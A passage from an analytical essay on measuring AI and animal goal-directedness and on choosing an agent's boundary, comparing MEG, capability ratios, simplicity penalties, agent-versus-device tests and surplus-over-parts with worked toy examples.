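Most of the models fell short of full goal-directedness. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably measure again, but moved on without doing so. Long conversations didn't fully explain the drop. The Gemini models generally did better when the researchers led them through the steps one by one in a single conversation than they did on the full task.

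The measure also separated goal-directedness from performance. No model was perfect at planning and building, but Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored very highly on goal-directedness because they built about as well in the full task as in the building subtask. GPT-4 and GPT-4o scored lower because they were nearly perfect at the building subtask but no better than the others at the full task. The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four tasks. Telling a model to "really go for it" helped, but its performance still fell short of its estimated capabilities.

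A forum comment on Everitt and colleagues' work, *GDM paper*, says that Gemini 2.0 and Claude 3.7 score above 95% and GPT-4 above 70%, and calls the test mostly saturated. It adds that the method needs tasks that split cleanly into steps, with performance on the steps predicting overall performance. Everitt and colleagues accept that their approach suits such tasks best. They must also assume that a short task requires less motivation than a long one. If a model doesn't fully use its abilities on the subtasks either, the researchers will underestimate what it can do.

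*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar gap between a model's ability to solve a maze and its use of that ability. The language model GPT-OSS-20B had to reach a goal square. When it needed a key to open a door on the way, it succeeded every time. When the researchers removed the door, which made the key useless, the model still picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wasted moves were towards the key.

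Arghal and colleagues also tried to decode the model's representation of the maze from its internal activity, and found that its moves were broadly consistent with that representation. This could help distinguish a mistaken belief from a weak goal. But examining a system's internal activity requires already knowing where the system's boundary is.

### What happens to a system that can do almost nothing?

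For a boundary search, the capability ratio has one clear advantage over the other repairs, which is that a fallible mouse can score as high as the door. If 80% is the best the mouse can do, it scores (0.8 − 0.5) / (0.8 − 0.5) = 1, the same as the door.

However, the door also scores (0.8 − 0.4) / (0.8 − 0.4) = 1, and so does the pair, at (0.8 − 0.25) / (0.8 − 0.25) = 1. If the mouse could have found the cheese 90% of the time but found it only 80%, its score drops to 0.75 and the pair's to 0.85. The door still scores 1, so it again has the highest score.

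| Candidate | MEG | MEG divided by its bound | Capability ratio, mouse at its best | Capability ratio, mouse capable of 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mouse | 0.19 | 0.28 | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| Door | 0.69 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Mouse and door | 0.74 | 0.53 | 1.00 | 0.85 |

Rajcic and Søgaard imagine replacing the mouse with a "cheese-craving stone" that can't move. They suggest that capability normalization could in theory handle such cases, because the stone's best available behaviour is so limited. The stone's actual, random and best performances are all equal, so the formula gives 0/0, and it seems right to leave the stone without a score.

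The score for the door that has rusted open depends on what random performance means. If it means choosing randomly between open and shut, the rusted door scores 1. If it means choosing randomly among the things this door can do, there is only one option, and the score is again 0/0. The second reading would distinguish the rusted door from one that the owner holds open, which MEG can't do. But we would need to know what each door could have done, and the probability tables record only what it does. We can give a language model a smaller task to see what it is capable of, but we have no such test for a candidate agent made of half a mouse and a clock.

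An object that can do almost nothing is a bigger problem for this ratio than one that can do nothing. The twig on the path can raise the mouse's chance of getting the cheese only from 80% to 80.1%. If it always lies in the better position, its ratio is (0.801 − 0.8005) / (0.801 − 0.8005) = 1, the same as for a mouse that does its best.

Such a small denominator also makes the ratio very sensitive to error. If we estimate the success rate from 1,000 runs, the typical error is about 0.013, roughly 25 times the denominator. A twig that lands in either position at random has a true ratio of 0, but a typical error in its favor would raise its estimate to about 25. Discarding values above 1 as mistakes would not solve the problem, because among thousands of twigs some would score just below 1 by chance, and a search for the highest score would pick them.

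## Does restricting the utility functions help?

Restricting the utility functions rules out many contrived goals but helps less with choosing a boundary. If a goal can't be about the candidate's own variables, the whole world no longer scores best, though the surroundings often reveal what the candidate did. Giving every candidate the same outside target makes their scores comparable, but someone has to choose the target in advance. If we prefer simple goals, the always-open door still ranks above the mouse, unless we also treat simple behaviour as unsurprising. As before, scores without a named source are calculated from the definitions.

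### Why some limit is needed

Without a limit on the utility functions, every behaviour maximizes one of them, because we can always define one that rewards exactly what the system does. MacDermott and colleagues avoid this by letting the target exclude the system's own actions. They add that another option is to "penalise more complex utility functions".

Both remedies are meant to improve the choice of goal. A boundary search compares candidates' scores, so a restriction can change which boundary is selected only if it lowers some scores more than others.

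### Leaving the candidate's own variables out of the goal

If the utility function can depend only on variables outside the candidate agent, the whole world is ruled out as a candidate because nothing lies outside it. But this restriction can still allow a utility function constructed to fit a candidate's behaviour.

The mouse that always goes left scores zero when the target is only whether it gets the cheese. If the utility function can also depend on where the cheese started, it can award a point when the mouse gets cheese that was on the left or misses cheese that was on the right. Going left is then the unique best policy, and the mouse scores 0.69. The cheese's starting position and the outcome together determine the mouse's move, even though the target doesn't include it.

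The same thing happens whenever the variables outside a candidate reveal both what it did and the values of its parents. The utility function made of the log probabilities of its choices can then be rewritten in terms of those outside variables, so the restriction doesn't change the score.

We could also ban the candidate's causes from the target, but this would exclude some real goals. MacDermott and colleagues point out that some agents take an instruction as an input, and that their goal-directedness is fully visible only if the target includes the instruction. Suppose a mouse's owner whistles high or low at random, and the mouse has learned to go right for high and left for low. The mouse scores 0.69 if the target includes both the whistle and where the mouse ends up. The ban would remove the whistle from the target, and the mouse would then score zero because it goes each way half the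 time.

The ban also gives different candidates different utility classes. In a world of 20 two-valued variables, a candidate with one variable has 19 outside it. Those 19 can take 524,288 combinations of values, and a utility function can value each combination differently. For a candidate with ten variables, the outside variables have only 1,024 combinations, and for a candidate with 19, they have two.

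Adding a variable to the candidate therefore adds a decision to explain and removes a possible target. Suppose the world contains only the always-left mouse's move and the direction of its footprints in the snow. The mouse alone scores 0.69, but the mouse and its footprints together score zero, because they affect nothing outside the boundary. The mouse does the same thing in both cases, but in the second the footprints, which are the evidence, are inside the boundary. The scattered set won in the row of eight variables because it kept such evidence outside.

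The size of the class matters even more when we estimate scores from limited data. Suppose a mouse moves completely at random in 100 different situations, and we see five moves in each. By chance, it will go left four times out of five in some situations and right four times out of five in others. A class that allows a separate preference for every situation can fit these chance patterns, so the mouse appears to score about 0.12 nats per move on average, more than half the true score of the mouse that finds the cheese 80% of the time. A class with a single preference for all 100 situations would gain only about 0.001 nats. A small candidate could therefore win partly because it has more outside variables to overfit with. Testing the fitted goals on fresh data would remove this error, but the candidates would still have different utility classes.

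### The same target for every candidate

The simplest way to make the comparison fair is to fix one target and consider only candidates that exclude it. Every candidate then has the same utility class.

Restricting the utility functions doesn't require knowing exactly what the agent wants. MacDermott and colleagues give the example of a content recommender that might be trying to influence a user's preferences, though we don't know in which direction. We could make those preferences the target and consider every utility function over them. But we still have to choose the target variable, and if the agent cares about something we didn't measure, its score may be misleadingly low, as a thermostat's would be if we chose a variable describing the cheese instead of the temperature.

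A fixed target also doesn't keep out helpful surroundings, as the always-open door showed.

We could fix a broader target by reserving a set of instruments, such as every thermometer, camera and weighing scale in the house. These always belong to the target and never to a candidate, so the utility class is large and the same for every candidate. However, we have then drawn part of the boundary by hand, since no agent can contain an instrument. The broader target also brings back pooling. If the instruments record both the cheese and the room's temperature, the mouse and the thermostat together can score arbitrarily close to 0.193 + 0.693 = 0.886, which is more than either scores alone.

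Another idea is to derive the goal from the environment. In *Intervention Complexity as a Canonical Reward and a Measure of Intelligence*, McCane (2026) proposes a measure of intelligence based on the environment rather than on an arbitrary external reward function. This could spare the observer from choosing a goal, but the observer must first know what the environment is. In a boundary search, the environment is whatever lies outside the candidate boundary, so the reward would change with the boundary.

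### Easy goals and narrow goals in CliffWorld

The CliffWorld experiments, in which an agent crosses a grid beside a cliff, show how much the utility class can matter even when the candidate stays the same. At each step, wind had a 30% chance of carrying the agent one square further up than it intended. The reward was +10 on a goal square, −10 on a cliff square and −1 anywhere else.

MacDermott and colleagues calculated one score using this reward and another using an unknown utility function. For the second, they trained a neural network with one hidden layer of 256 units to assign a utility to each state. The utility depended only on where the agent was, so this class already excluded utility functions that depend on the agent's own actions.

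In one experiment, they enlarged the goal from one square to four and scored an optimal policy for each version. The unknown-utility scores are averages over several runs of the network:

| Goal squares | Score for the true reward | Score with an unknown utility function |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37.8 | 34.3 |
| 2 | 21.4 | 32.1 |
| 3 | 16.8 | 33.6 |
| 4 | 18.9 | 35.4 |

The score for the true reward mostly fell because, when many policies do well, doing well is weaker evidence that a system is trying to do well. The unknown-utility score stayed high because a narrower goal that rewards only the nearest squares is harder to satisfy, so satisfying it is stronger evidence.

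The gap was much larger when they made the agent clumsy:

| Share of random moves | Score for the true reward | Score with an unknown utility function |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.4 | 26.1 |
| 30% | 0.95 | 11.0 |
| 50% | 0.20 | 2.9 |
| 70% | 0.003 | 0.10 |
| 90% | 0.008 | 0.091 |

The reason is probably the cliff, where a random move can lower the score so much that even an agent that rarely moves at random does much worse than an optimal one. MEG then predicts the agent's behaviour using the most random policy with the same low score, and that policy makes mistakes everywhere. The neural network can instead find a utility function that penalizes the agent's random moves less.

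This difference could change which boundary a search picks. An always-open door with two positions scores 0.69. Four such doors would outscore an agent that makes good moves 90% of the time if the search uses the true reward, but it would take 38 if the search uses the unknown utility function. A richer class of utility functions can therefore raise a fallible agent's score relative to its reliable surroundings, although it also makes overfitting easier.

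### Preferring simple goals

Instead of banning contrived goals, we could make them expensive. Vanessa Kosoy, a researcher in AI alignment (the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend), has proposed a measure that does this. *PreDCA*, an overview of one of her talks, gives its two parts. The first is how hard it would be to do as well by chance:

g(π | U) = −log₂ P(a random policy does at least as well as π, according to U)

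The first part, g(π | U), resembles optimization power but compares policies instead of outcomes. The second part, K(U), is the *Kolmogorov complexity* of the utility function, the length in bits of the shortest computer program that calculates it. A program counts as an agent to the extent that g(π | U) − K(U) is high. Subtracting K(U) is meant to keep a table, for example, from counting as an agent because it is very good at being exactly the table it is now.

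*Finding Goals in the World Model* (2022) builds on this measure in a proposal for giving an AI the goals of one particular person, the operator. The AI would first learn a model that predicts the world, including the operator, and then infer what the operator wants:

P(U) ∝ 2^g(π | U) × 2^−K(U)

Each extra bit of g doubles the probability of a utility function, and each extra bit of program length halves it. Since g can be high without being infinite, the operator doesn't have to be perfectly rational. The hope is that the formula will count a mistake as a lapse in competence rather than as a strange exception in the operator's goals.

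To see why simplicity matters, suppose a system faces 100 situations with two options each, and a random policy picks each option with equal probability. If the system's choices follow no pattern, a contrived utility function that rewards exactly those choices gives it a g of 100 bits, because only one policy in 2¹⁰⁰ does as well. But the program for this utility function has to contain the list of choices, which takes about 100 bits, and a little extra code to use the list. Subtracting the program's length from g leaves a total slightly below zero. A mouse that finds the cheese in all 100 situations also has a g of 100 bits, but if the program for "get the cheese" takes 20 bits, its total is 80 bits.

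However, the penalty doesn't exclude simple behaviour. If the program for "go left" takes 10 bits, a mouse that always goes left has a total of 90 and scores higher than the mouse that always finds the cheese. A complete description of a table would be very long, as *PreDCA* points out, but "stay where you are" is short.

### What a simplicity penalty does to the boundary

The penalty K(U) depends only on the utility function U, so it is the same for two candidates that share U and can't change which of them ranks higher.

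For example, suppose we observe 100 trials in which the mouse goes the right way 80 times and the door is open every time. The goal is to get as many pieces of cheese as possible. To find g, we replace the candidate's choices with coin flips and leave everything else as it was:

| Candidate | What a random policy has to do | g in bits |
|---|---|---|
| Mouse | Go the right way at least 80 times | 31 |
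| Door | Be open in all 80 trials when the mouse goes the right way | 80 |
| Mouse and door | Get both right at least 80 times | 99 |

If the program for this goal takes 20 bits, the totals are 11 for the mouse, 60 for the door and 79 for the pair, so the ranking doesn't change.

These scores depend heavily on what we mean by a random policy, though. *Finding Goals in the World Model* assumes a prior distribution over policies but doesn't specify one. Suppose we generate policies by writing random programs, so that a policy with a 10-bit program has a probability of at least 2⁻¹⁰. If "always open" takes 10 bits, the door's g is at most 10 bits instead of 80, because a random program has at least that probability of doing the same thing. The mouse has to respond to the cheese, so its policy should take a longer program. If "go towards the cheese" takes 15 bits, the mouse's g is at most 15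 bits.

If the true values are near these limits, the mouse ranks above the door. This is an improvement, because the door no longer gets separate credit for each trial it stays open. But the pair could still score about 25 bits, so the search would probably still include the door. The differences are also only a few bits, and Kolmogorov complexity depends on the programming language, so in a world this small, changing the language could reverse the ranking.

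For more capable agents, we would also have to account for running time. A program that tries every possible game and picks the best move is short, so perfect chess would look unimpressive if we considered only program length. But no computer could finish running that program, and a good chess player is impressive partly because she plays well without trying every game.

Penalizing complex utility functions doesn't prevent pooling either. Suppose two unconnected agents each have a g of 100 bits and a utility function that takes 20 bits to describe. Subtracting the description length gives each a score of 80. Now treat the pair as one agent that maximizes the sum of the two utilities. A random policy matches the pair's performance only if it is perfect at both tasks, so the combined g is 200. The combined utility function takes about 40 bits, plus a few to add the two parts together. The pair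 therefore scores just under 160, and the search would return it instead of either agent alone.

### Finding the operator

Kosoy's formula includes the boundary explicitly. In *PreDCA*, an agent consists of a program and the boundary that its inputs and outputs cross, and the utility depends on what would happen if a different policy were running inside that boundary. But the penalty applies to the utility function, not the boundary.

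Adding a penalty for the boundary's description might not help much. In *infra-Bayesian physicalism*, Kosoy and Appel argue that the division between an agent and its environment is not a clearly defined property of the physical universe. They note that linking inputs and outputs to a computer takes about as much information as linking them to a random clump of dust.

In a reply to a comment on *Finding Goals in the World Model*, one participant describes something close to a boundary search, in which we would measure the intelligence of every computation in the world model, if we could go through them all, and discard those that score low. The post acknowledges that it is unclear, even in principle, how to list the computations in a neural network's model of the world. It tests its method only on a very small example in which the agent's boundary is already given.

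They also don't expect the operator to score highest. They worry that the method might find many things, such as chess programs, evolution and thermometers, with higher "intelligence" than a human and simpler goals. The proposal therefore relies on a classifier to identify which computations look like the operator.

*PreDCA* describes some of the tests such a classifier might use. The user must have been able to prevent the AI from existing, and must be closely connected to it when it starts up, like someone with their hands on its keyboard. The user's g should also be in the normal range for humans, which excludes candidates that score too high or too low. These tests may work better for finding a particular person than choosing the boundary with the highest score, but only because we already know a lot about what we are looking for.

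Simplicity may not identify the right goal even when we know the agent's boundary. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, show that if we don't know how rational an agent is, we can't uniquely divide its behaviour into a goal and a way of pursuing it. Even a reasonable preference for simple explanations doesn't separate the true division from others that would lead to very bad decisions. For example, a mouse that always finds the cheese might want cheese and be good at getting it, or it might hate cheese and always choose the worst option for itself. The second explanation takes hardly any longer to describe than the first. They conclude that we need some assumptions about what counts as rational that observation alone can't provide.

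This is a serious problem if we want to help the mouse, but less so if we only want to find it, because MEG gives both explanations the same score and the boundary stays the same whichever is true.

### How detailed is a goal?

Rajcic and Søgaard see a difficulty in telling a goal from a more detailed version of it, and the same difficulty arises with the mouse. A mouse that runs to the cheese might want this piece of cheese or any piece. It might want to eat the cheese now, or claim it now and eat it later. It might want only the protein. They doubt that precise definitions would solve this, since they would be impractical and might not carry over from toy examples to real ones.

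A simplicity prior gives a partial answer. If every piece of cheese the mouse has seen was yellow, "get cheese" and "get yellow cheese" predict the same behaviour, and the prior gives more weight to "get cheese" because it is shorter. But that weighting isn't evidence about the mouse's goal, and we would have to offer the mouse white cheese to find out more.

Looking inside the system may not settle the matter either. Rajcic and Søgaard trained up to 1,000 simple neural networks, each on one of two tasks, then trained classifiers to tell from a network's weights which task it had learned. The classifiers did no better than chance. Rajcic and Søgaard take this as evidence that networks don't encode goals directly, and that very different weights can serve the same goal. They acknowledge that the type of classifier might explain the result, though linear and non-linear ones both failed. The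 result shows that it can be hard to infer a network's goal from its raw weights, but it doesn't rule out better ways of reading them.

They conclude that goal-directedness can't be measured objectively. They aim this argument partly at researchers who follow Dennett. If ascribing a goal to a system is justified whenever it helps predict what the system does, then several goals can be equally justified for the same system. A researcher who accepts this can't also claim that a score measures a property the system has independently of the model.

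### Relative but not arbitrary

The best reply from Dennett's side is to accept that the score is relative and say what it is relative to. *Formalising the intentional stance 1* (2024) does this by quoting an earlier definition of an "as-if agent". A system is an as-if agent relative to a theory of rationality, with particular settings, if its effects on its environment are roughly the decisions that are rational under that theory. Similarly, once we have fixed the variables, the utility class and the baseline, MEG isn't a matter of opinion, because it has a definite value that two observers can both calculate.

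Rajcic and Søgaard say they are open to treating goal-directedness measures as useful tools, provided that researchers state the assumptions prominently and use the measures only in suitable settings. The remaining disagreement is mostly about the word "objective".

The reply works well for goals. If "get cheese" and "get yellow cheese" predict the mouse's behaviour equally well, the mouse gets the same score with either one, and finding the boundary doesn't require choosing between them.

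It works less well when the level of detail changes the ranking of candidates. Suppose one mouse always goes left and another finds its cheese 80% of the time, each in its own corridor. If the target records only whether each mouse gets its cheese, the first scores zero and the second 0.19. If the target also records which end of the corridor each mouse reaches, the first scores 0.69 and the second still scores 0.19. Each ranking is correct for its target, but the search can return only one winner, and MEG provides no way to choose between the targets.

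Choosing a simpler theory of rationality doesn't necessarily solve this. *Formalising the intentional stance 1* replaces general utility functions with a single goal event, and treats the agent as trying to make that event as likely as possible. Under this restriction, MEG's utility function can take only two values, such as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. But "the mouse ends up on the left" is an event, so the always-left mouse still scores 0.69 when the target records where it ends up. "All ten mice get their cheese" is also an event, and ten mice that each succeed 80% of the time still score 1.93 as a single agent.

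## Does it help to compare with a mechanical explanation or with the separate parts?

Each comparison fixes one problem and leaves another. If we require a goal to predict better than a mechanical rule, the always-open door loses its advantage, but ten unconnected mice still score higher than one. Subtracting the parts' separate scores removes the ten mice's advantage, but then a working thermostat scores zero and a set of redundant smoke alarms scores well. Scores without a named source are calculated from the definitions.

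### What should a goal have to beat?

MEG compares a goal's predictions with uniform chance, and the capability ratio of Everitt and colleagues also uses a policy that picks actions uniformly at random as its baseline. Any reliable behavior beats that baseline, including that of a door that is always open. But attributing a goal to the door adds little if "it's always open" predicts its behavior just as well.

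We can't use the best mechanical prediction as the baseline, because the network's own table for a variable is a mechanical description of it, and by Gibbs' inequality no goal can predict the variable better than that table. Every candidate would score zero or less. So we have to limit either the information the mechanical baseline can use or the length of its description.

The simplest limit is to give the mechanical explanation no information about the situation, so that it predicts using only how often each variable takes each value overall. For the door, this baseline predicts "open" every time and is always right. For the mouse that finds the cheese 80% of the time, it predicts no better than chance, because the mouse goes left half the time overall.

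| Candidate | Compared with uniform chance | Compared with overall frequencies |
|---|---|---|
| Mouse | 0.193 | 0.193 |
| Door | 0.693 | 0 |
| Mouse and door | 0.736 | 0.043 |

The mouse by itself now has the highest score, which none of the size penalties achieved. The rock in the pipe now scores zero, and so does the scattered set in the row of eight variables that are always 0. The compact block in the row with a random start still scores 4.16. In general, a candidate can't score more than the total information its variables carry about their direct causes, so a part that never responds to anything gets no credit.

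Unfortunately, the result depends on how we record the mouse's move. In their version of the example, MacDermott and colleagues record the move as towards the cheese or away from it, instead of left or right. The baseline then assigns 80% probability to a move towards the cheese, so the mouse scores zero.

This baseline also gives full credit to anything that passes a signal on. Suppose the mouse gets the cheese by pushing a lever left or right, and the lever always moves the way the mouse pushes it. The lever goes each way half the time, and copying the push gets the mouse the cheese most often, so the lever scores 0.69, while the mouse still scores 0.19. To deal with levers and thermostats, the mechanical explanation has to be able to use inputs.

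### Weighing agents against devices

In *Agents and Devices*, Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018) describe the same behaviour as the output of a *device* and as the output of an *agent*, then use Bayes' rule to decide between the two descriptions. A device is a rule that turns inputs into outputs. An agent is a goal together with a planner that works out which actions serve it.

There are many possible devices and many possible agents, so they average over each class. Let M_d be the probability that the average device would produce the observed outputs from the observed inputs, and M_g the same for the average agent. They give the two classes equal prior probability, so:

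P(agent | behaviour) = M_g / (M_d + M_g)

Each class also needs a prior over its members. In the ideal version, a device whose program takes ℓ bits gets a weight of 2^−ℓ, so shorter programs count for more. Goals can get weights the same way.

Three informal examples show how this is supposed to work. We could say that a falling stone wants to reach the ground, but we'd still have to explain why it follows a parabola, which Newton's laws already predict. A thermostat is a borderline case, because "if it's too cold, start heating" and "keep the temperature close to the setting" are about equally simple. The policy network in AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, reacts to each position without searching ahead, but its mechanical description is an enormous list of numbers, while "it wants to win" is short.

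### Six paths through a grid

Orseau and colleagues tested the idea on a triangle moving around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. They chose the triangle's path themselves, and the method had to classify the triangle as an agent or a device.

The devices could use only the triangle's last move and what was in the cell ahead of it. Four moves and six kinds of cell give 24 situations, so there are 4²⁴ (about 280 trillion) ways to assign a move to each situation. The method allowed for errors by giving each situation its own unknown probabilities for the four moves, with a uniform prior over those probabilities.

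The agents had four equally weighted possible goals, one for each balloon. An agent took a best move towards its balloon with probability 1 − ε and some other move with probability ε. The method averaged over every error rate ε from 0 to 1, so it didn't assume that agents were competent.

The table gives the negative natural logarithm of the probability that each class assigned to the path. Lower numbers mean better predictions.

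| Path | Device | Agent | Better explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| In circles for 25 steps | 18.0 | 37.5 | Device |
| Following the walls | 20.1 | 45.6 | Device |
| Straight to the magenta balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 | Agent |
| To the blue balloon in 66 steps instead of 36 | 83.5 | 72.0 | Agent |
| Towards magenta, then to green | 64.5 | 30.3 | Agent |
| 100 random moves | 141.6 | 144.1 | Device, with probability 0.92 |

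(For wall-following, these figures imply a gap of 25.5, but the posterior printed in the paper implies 17.2. The device wins easily either way.)

The rule "when there is a wall in front, turn right" explains wall-following without a goal, though Orseau and colleagues admit that it's tempting to say the triangle wants to avoid walls. For the path that changes direction, the result depends heavily on the class of agents. The score is 30.3 when agents can switch goals partway through. With a single fixed goal, it is 92.1, and the device explanation wins.

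Comparing two classes shows only which one scores better, and both may score poorly. On the random path, guessing uniformly would score 100 × ln 4 = 138.6, which is better than either class. The result "device" therefore means only that the device class scored less badly than the other.

On the path to the magenta balloon, some of the agent's lead of 6.9 nats may come from extra information rather than from having a goal. The agents' planner had access to the triangle's position on the grid, while the devices had access only to the cell ahead and the last move.

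### What happens to the door, the thermostat and the mouse?

We can apply the same counting method to the boundary search. Suppose we watch the always-open door for 100 runs. The device class has one unknown number, how often the door is open. With a uniform prior over that number, the probability of seeing "open" 100 times is 1/101. The agent class also has one unknown number, the error rate, and gives the same probability of 1/101. So the 100 runs leave the probability that the door is an agent at ½.

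The thermostat faces two situations, a cold room and a warm one. If each comes up 50 times, the device class has two numbers to fit and gives perfect behaviour a probability of 1/51 × 1/51 = 1/2,601. The agent class still gives it 1/101, so the agent class is ahead by a factor of about 26, or 3.2 nats. The mouse has the same two-way choice. If it goes the right way 40 times out of 50 on each side, the agent class is ahead by a factor of about 5, or 1.6 nats.

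| Evidence from 100 runs, in nats | Goal against uniform chance (100 × MEG) | Agent against device |
|---|---|---|
| Always-open door | 69.3 | 0 |
| Thermostat | 69.3 | 3.2 |
| Mouse | 19.3 | 1.6 |

The thermostat's lead over the mouse shrinks from 50 nats to less than two. The remaining evidence in the thermostat's favour also grows very slowly, reaching 7.8 nats after 10,000 runs, compared with 6,931 when the comparison is with uniform chance. The device's only disadvantage is that it has one more number to learn than the agent does.

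The mechanical baseline also stops a modeller from raising the door's score by listing more positions. If the door has 1,000 possible positions, its MEG score is 6.9 nats on every run. A device needs that same amount of information, about 10 bits, only once to specify the position the door is stuck in.

But the mouse has lost its advantage too. In a world with only two situations, the rule "cheese on the left, go left; cheese on the right, go right" completely describes a perfect mouse without mentioning that it wants cheese.

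### When a goal is shorter than a table

Goals become useful when there are more situations. Suppose the cheese can be in any of 100 places in a maze, and the mouse has four possible first moves. The walls are irregular, so no simple rule gives the right move. A table of responses needs 2 bits for each place, or 200 bits.

The alternative is to describe a goal and a planner that finds routes through the maze. Suppose the planner takes 60 bits and the goal takes 20. These numbers are made up, but the argument needs only that they don't grow with the number of places. The goal explanation then takes 80 bits, which is 120 fewer than the table. With 40 places, the two would be the same length. In the two-way corridor, the goal explanation is much longer than the table, which needs only 2 bits there.

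So under this comparison, a perfect mouse isn't much of an agent in a corridor but is in a large maze, which seems right to me. *Agency cannot be a purely quantum phenomenon* (2025) makes a related argument about agents' internal workings, that lookup tables are practical only in relatively simple environments. A system that relies on a table can only interpolate naively when it faces an unfamiliar input or a new kind of goal. An observer who relies on a table has the same problem. If we've seen the mouse respond to 60 of the 100 places, our table doesn't cover the other 40, but we can predict all of them from the goal.

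But the saving depends on what we allow as a mechanical description. A program that contains a planner and the goal "get cheese" is also a rule that turns inputs into outputs. Orseau and colleagues point out that if devices can be any program, weighted only by length, then describing an agent as a device takes at most a fixed number of extra bits, which is the length of the planner's code. In our example, that limits the saving to 60 bits, however large the maze is.

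They also suggest penalizing devices for computing time, since planning is slow. But if agents can still plan without a penalty, this may penalize devices too heavily, and everything may start to look like an agent. They suggest correcting this by doubling the penalty for the length of the goal. This might work, but the answer then depends on how we balance the two penalties, and they present the result as relative to an observer in any case.

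*Formalising the intentional stance 1* raises a more general difficulty by proving that any deterministic behaviour is the uniquely best behaviour for some imagined environment and success condition. In the simplest construction, the system believes that doing anything other than what it does would make success impossible. We therefore can't hope to find a feature of behaviour that only agents have, and the paper names *Agents and Devices* as an approach that has to overcome this difficulty.

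Penalizing length is a reasonable reply. As with Kosoy's simplicity penalty, a contrived goal has to contain the list of moves it rewards, so it is always longer than the table it copies. *Formalising the intentional stance 1* has no such penalty and offers no way to rank the possible goals. It suggests that the answer may lie in limits on memory and computation. *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025) adds that trying to separate agents from non-agents by experiment assumes we already have well-defined classes of each. This applies to *Agents and Devices*, where somebody chose the 24 situations and the four balloons.

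Instead of comparing predictions, we could also ask whether a system's internal states can be consistently read as beliefs, as Biehl and Virgo (2022) do in *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs*. (A POMDP is a decision problem in which the agent can't observe everything that matters.) If a state stands for a belief, the next state must stand for that belief correctly updated on the new input. A system either passes or fails this test, so there is no score to maximize. The test also requires us to already know which states are internal.

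### Ten mice still beat one

Orseau and colleagues assume "a clearly identified system" with known inputs and outputs, so they never compare boundaries. If we do compare them, using a mechanical explanation as the baseline doesn't prevent pooling.

Suppose ten mice are in ten separate mazes, each with 100 places for its cheese. Tables for all ten take 2,000 bits. The ten goals take 200 bits and a shared planner takes 60, for a total of 260. This saves 1,740 bits, more than ten times the 120 saved for a single mouse, because we describe the planner only once.

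Ranking by the probability of being an agent gives the same order as ranking by the saving. A lead of 6.9 nats, as on the path to the magenta balloon, means odds of more than 900 to 1. Ten unconnected triangles on the same kind of path would have a lead of 69 nats if we multiplied their probabilities together. The probability of being an agent rounds to 1 in both cases, but it is closer to 1 for the group than for the single triangle.

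The search can still select the doors if there are enough of them. Suppose the way to the cheese has 100 doors, each stuck in one of two positions, and the positions that let the mouse through follow no pattern. Listing the positions takes 100 bits, while describing the goal and the planner takes 80, so the explanation with a goal scores better. Perhaps it should, since 100 doors are very unlikely to be set correctly by accident. But this is evidence about whoever set the doors, and the search would return the doors instead.

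### Subtracting what the parts score separately

Pooling raises a candidate's score because the scores of its parts add up, so an obvious remedy is to subtract them. For a candidate divided into parts, the *surplus over parts* is its score minus the sum of the parts' scores. We can return to MEG with its uniform baseline to see what this subtraction does by itself.

| Candidate | Sum of separate scores | Score together | Surplus |
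|---|---|---|---|
| 80% mouse and always-open door | 0.886 | 0.736 | −0.150 |
| Two 80% mice in separate corridors | 0.385 | 0.385 | 0 |
| Two perfect mice sharing one cheese | 0 | at least 0.69 | at least 0.69 |

The first two results are what we wanted. Grouping the mouse with the door lowers the total, at least when the goal is only about the cheese. With the more detailed target that also records the door, the surplus can get as close to zero as we like. The two unconnected mice have no surplus, so grouping them gains nothing.

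In the third case, both mice see where the cheese is and go to it, though one mouse is enough to get it. Like the two smoke alarms in the burning house, each scores zero alone, because the other mouse gets the cheese anyway. The most random policy that still guarantees the cheese has one mouse always go the right way and the other toss a coin. This policy predicts the first mouse perfectly and the second no better than chance, so the pair scores ln 2 = 0.69.

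We could also have made the second mouse the reliable one, so there are two most random policies here. MacDermott and colleagues prove that the most random policy is unique only for Markov decision processes, in which each decision can take the whole current state into account. Here, neither mouse knows what the other is doing. The tie doesn't matter because both policies predict equally well. A less competent version of the goal predicts better and brings the score to about 0.9, as it did for the alarms.

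So the surplus is positive when parts back each other up, not merely when they work together. The three-part thermostat scores 2.08 as a whole and 0.69 for each part, so its surplus is zero, the same as for two mice that have never met. The compact block in the row of eight variables also has a surplus of zero. When MEG scores one part, it leaves the others working as they actually do, so each link in a chain gets full credit for the chain's success, leaving no surplus.

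A mouse that has to make two correct turns in a row, and gets each right 80% of the time, has no surplus either. But two stones that each block the same pipe score zero separately and about 0.9 together. This is a serious problem for the search, because maximizing the surplus favors the stones over the thermostat and the mouse.

### Which parts should we subtract?

A single variable can't be divided, so its surplus is undefined. If we subtract nothing from its score, the always-open door again scores highest, at 0.69. If we exclude single variables, the search can't return the mouse in the corridor, whose behaviour is a single variable. Whether a mouse is eligible would then depend on whether the modeller used one variable or several to describe it.

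A larger set can be divided in more than one way, and the surplus depends on which division we choose. Suppose two houses each have two smoke alarms, and either alarm would wake the family. The set of four alarms has a surplus of about 1.8 over the four single alarms, twice that of one house, so pooling the houses raises the score again. The surplus is zero if we compare the set with the two houses instead. To prevent pooling, we need to try every division and keep the smallest surplus.

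The thesis *Formal approaches to a definition of agents* (2017) does this with a different quantity. It takes a pattern, meaning particular values for some set of variables across space and time, and measures how much more probable the whole is than its parts would suggest:

ln [ P(whole pattern) / product of P(each part) ]

The thesis then takes the minimum over all divisions (the "weakest link" approach) and treats a pattern as a possible entity if this minimum is positive. Single variables don't qualify, because they have no divisions. The thesis accepts every pattern that passes, whereas our search must return the highest-scoring one.

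The value can be negative, like the surplus of the mouse and the door. Suppose the two halves of a pattern occur together 50% of the time, and each occurs alone 25% of the time. Each half then occurs 75% of the time in total, so if the halves were independent, we'd expect to see them together about 56% of the time. They actually occur together less often, and the value is ln (0.5 / 0.75²) = −0.12.

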